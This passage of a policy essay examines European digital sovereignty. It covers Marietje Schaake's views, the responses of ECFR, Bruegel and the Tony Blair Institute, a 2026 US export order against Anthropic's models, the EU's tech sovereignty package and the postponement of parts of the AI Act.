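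Schaake sees government purchasing as the main instrument. In *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat*, written for a Dutch Senate hearing in May 2025, Schaake (2025) wrote that the companies gaining power from digitisation in the Netherlands, from cloud computing to cybersecurity, are mostly American. She told Radsch that European taxpayers are "feeding the monster that's attacking them". She asked for stricter terms for new contracts and for criteria that would let governments cancel existing ones. She was also impatient with slogans, and struggled to name anything that governments did differently from day to day because of digital sovereignty.

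Her next column on the subject with a title on record is *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, from January 2026. A subscription lasts only while the supplier is willing and able to provide the service. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) describes the case in ECFR's *Get over your X*.

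### How much Europe should build

When Radsch asked whether Europe could realistically replace so much American technology, Schaake replied that "we haven't tried" and that she would judge the attempt once somebody had made it. She was encouraged by Ukraine, which became a leading producer of drones within a few years because it had to.

The European Chips Act set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the EU's auditors expect about 11.3%. The EU's planned satellite network, IRIS2, was supposed to start in 2027 and now won't operate before 2031. ECFR reports both setbacks and still recommends that Europe build its own technology, but only "just enough" to escape the most dangerous dependencies. Verdi would start with space, chips, cloud computing and AI, and reserve European suppliers for the most critical state functions, such as defence and public administration. Farms, schools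 and hotels could keep using American products at lower risk. He also doesn't want European oligopolies to replace American ones.

His figures show why he is selective. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of Europe's cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025. Customers prefer the American companies partly because they offer everything from storage and email to AI tools in one place, and leaving is awkward and expensive. In AI, the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's data centres would together provide only 2% of the world's computing power by 2027. Verdi would raise the EU's share to 5% and later 10%.

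Verdi and Schaake agree on the danger, but Verdi relies less on Trump to explain it. In his last weeks in office, President Biden limited the number of American AI chips that many countries, including some EU members, could import. He did so to keep the chips from reaching China, not to punish Europe. A friendlier president would therefore not remove the problem, which makes Verdi's case stronger. Verdi also differs from Schaake in tactics. He would offer Washington concessions, such as help in keeping its lead in the most advanced chips, and would avoid even mentioning the Eurostack.

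The think tank Bruegel raises a different objection. Its *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe gains more from using the best foreign models well than from building its own. According to the paper, a lead in developing models rarely lasts, because computing becomes more efficient and rivals can learn from a finished model. European manufacturers could instead adapt existing models to their own data and production lines, which might yield the productivity gains that the United States has yet to see.

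Bruegel agrees with Schaake that the EU should enforce its laws more strictly, but disagrees with her about buying European. It argues that a supplier's nationality matters less than the rules it obeys, and that European companies are no more virtuous than others. Its example is Capgemini, a French firm that took a contract with the American immigration enforcement agency. Schaake ought to find this persuasive, since her case against self-regulation never depended on where a company came from. But the argument doesn't address coercion. A foreign supplier that obeys every European law may still have to obey an order from its own government, and American authorities can legally request data that American cloud companies store abroad. Bruegel does allow for some European computing capacity in case of disruption, which brings it closer to Verdi than the paper's title suggests.

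The bluntest criticism is that advocates of digital sovereignty confuse it with self-sufficiency. In the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025), three former prime ministers, Tony Blair, Sanna Marin and Matteo Renzi, call building a domestic alternative for every technology "economically infeasible and strategically confused". They define sovereignty as "leverage and choice", and think Europe's large market and advanced manufacturing already give it bargaining power. Schaake has never asked for a European version of everything, though she came close when she asked Radsch what it means for a state not to control "the entire stack" of its communications.

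Europe has leverage in ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need, but leverage is only useful to a government willing to use it. ECFR notes that the EU didn't retaliate against Trump's tariffs in early 2025, partly because it relies on the United States for its defence. The Tony Blair Institute also blames European regulation, particularly the AI Act, for holding back companies, but its own history of the problem weakens that argument. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook all started before many of the rules in question existed, and the Commission was already worried about Europe's lag in 1993. This supports what Schaake had told Futurepolis about innovation.

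### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate American citizens from everyone else, so it blocked public access to both models worldwide. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after the company negotiated new cybersecurity safeguards and testing with federal agencies, according to *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026).

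Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the news confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported that politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for European AI.

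Schaake was right that Washington could cut Europeans off from a product overnight. The order fits much less well with her picture of companies allied with the government, because Anthropic was its target and lost its American customers too. Meyers says the motive was fear that foreigners would use the models for cyberattacks, so the order was not a punishment for European regulation.

It also makes Bruegel's advice look riskier, since a business can adopt the best foreign AI only while it is on sale. An eighteen-day interruption is bearable for a company with a substitute but much worse for a hospital without one. A European substitute for these models would have been hard to find. ECFR puts Mistral's share of the world market for language models at 2% and ranks it below its American rivals on capability tests. A more realistic first step for Europe would be to keep essential records and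 services running on computers it controls.

### What European companies and the EU did in 2026

Some of the companies on which a Eurostack would depend want lighter regulation. On 6 May 2026, the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint appeal in several European newspapers, after meeting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The Star's *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026) quotes their complaint that Europe "is still debating regulation" more than three years after ChatGPT. The full text, Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, calls for "agile guardrails" in place of detailed requirements, easier mergers, support for European innovation and a permanent forum with political leaders. The executives present these measures as a way to achieve technological sovereignty.

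The appeal is difficult for Schaake because she wants both strong European suppliers and strict rules for them. Complaints about overlapping rules may be justified even when the companies making them would profit from fewer rules. Yet the risk of regulatory capture is the same whether the lobbyist works for Microsoft or Siemens. The seven companies have since formed a standing lobby group with direct access to von der Leyen, and The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports criticism of how close this brings them to policymaking.

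The Commission announced its own plans on 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic. In *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (European Commission, 2026), von der Leyen said that Europe can't risk depending on others for the technology its hospitals and energy grids rely on. The package combined two proposed laws (a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act) with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in energy.

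The cloud proposal comes closest to what Schaake had asked for, because it works through government purchasing. Member states would assess the risk of a foreign government shutting down a public service or reading its data, and assign each activity a level of protection. At the lowest level, the provider would have to store and process data in the EU. Higher levels would require more independence from foreign countries, and only European companies could win some of the most sensitive contracts.

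Meyers doubts that this would change much. The Commission estimates that the rules would exclude non-EU providers from between 1% and 10% of government cloud contracts. It recently bought €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services, while member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the big American providers. The Commission also found that no European provider could do without foreign-controlled hardware, and its proposal relaxes the hardware requirement. Outside the reserved contracts, American companies with large legal and technical teams might meet the new conditions more easily than small European ones. Meyers still approves of starting with the public sector, where the government itself bears the cost of being cautious.

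The package's headline figures include €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) explains that these are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise, and Meyers finds little new public funding behind them. *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty*, a Project Syndicate commentary carried on the website of von Thun's institute, welcomes the package but expects it to fall short unless the EU also tackles market concentration. That argument follows directly from the 2025 essay, in which Schaake and von Thun relied on competition law to make room for European companies.

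Meanwhile the EU postponed much of its AI Act. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 delay most duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Many of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply are still unfinished. The amendments also strengthen the AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and ban AI that produces sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The new bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

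In October 2025 Schaake told Radsch that Europe needed "absolute clarity" that it would enforce the laws it had adopted, whoever objected. She was worried mainly about the Digital Services Act and about von der Leyen, who she said had urged a commissioner to keep quiet about a competition case against Google. A delay that elected legislators have voted for is more legitimate than quiet non-enforcement. But the delayed rules cover AI in hiring, policing and access to public services, the areas where Schaake most often asked how people could detect discrimination.

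### *De Machtscode* and a conversation about American policy

Schaake took these themes to Dutch readers in 2026 with *De Machtscode* ("The Power Code"), a short book about the struggle for power behind AI, which the bookseller Hoeksteen Boekhandel describes as a pamphlet. Schaake warns that schools, the army and the government all use AI, and that each new use hands over more democratic control. She asks who receives that control and how Europe and the Netherlands should respond politically. Her emphasis on everyday use places some responsibility on the people and institutions that adopt AI, as well as the companies that sell it.

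In May, Schaake discussed the American approach to AI with two law scholars, Kate Klonick and Kevin Frazier, on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake, 2026). They also discussed what she calls the "privatization of policy" and her fear that a "rule of code" is replacing the rule of law. Six weeks later, the order against Anthropic showed how much power the American government still had over AI companies. Europeans had no say in the order, so Schaake could regard it as proof of Europe's dependence, but hardly as an example of a tech coup.
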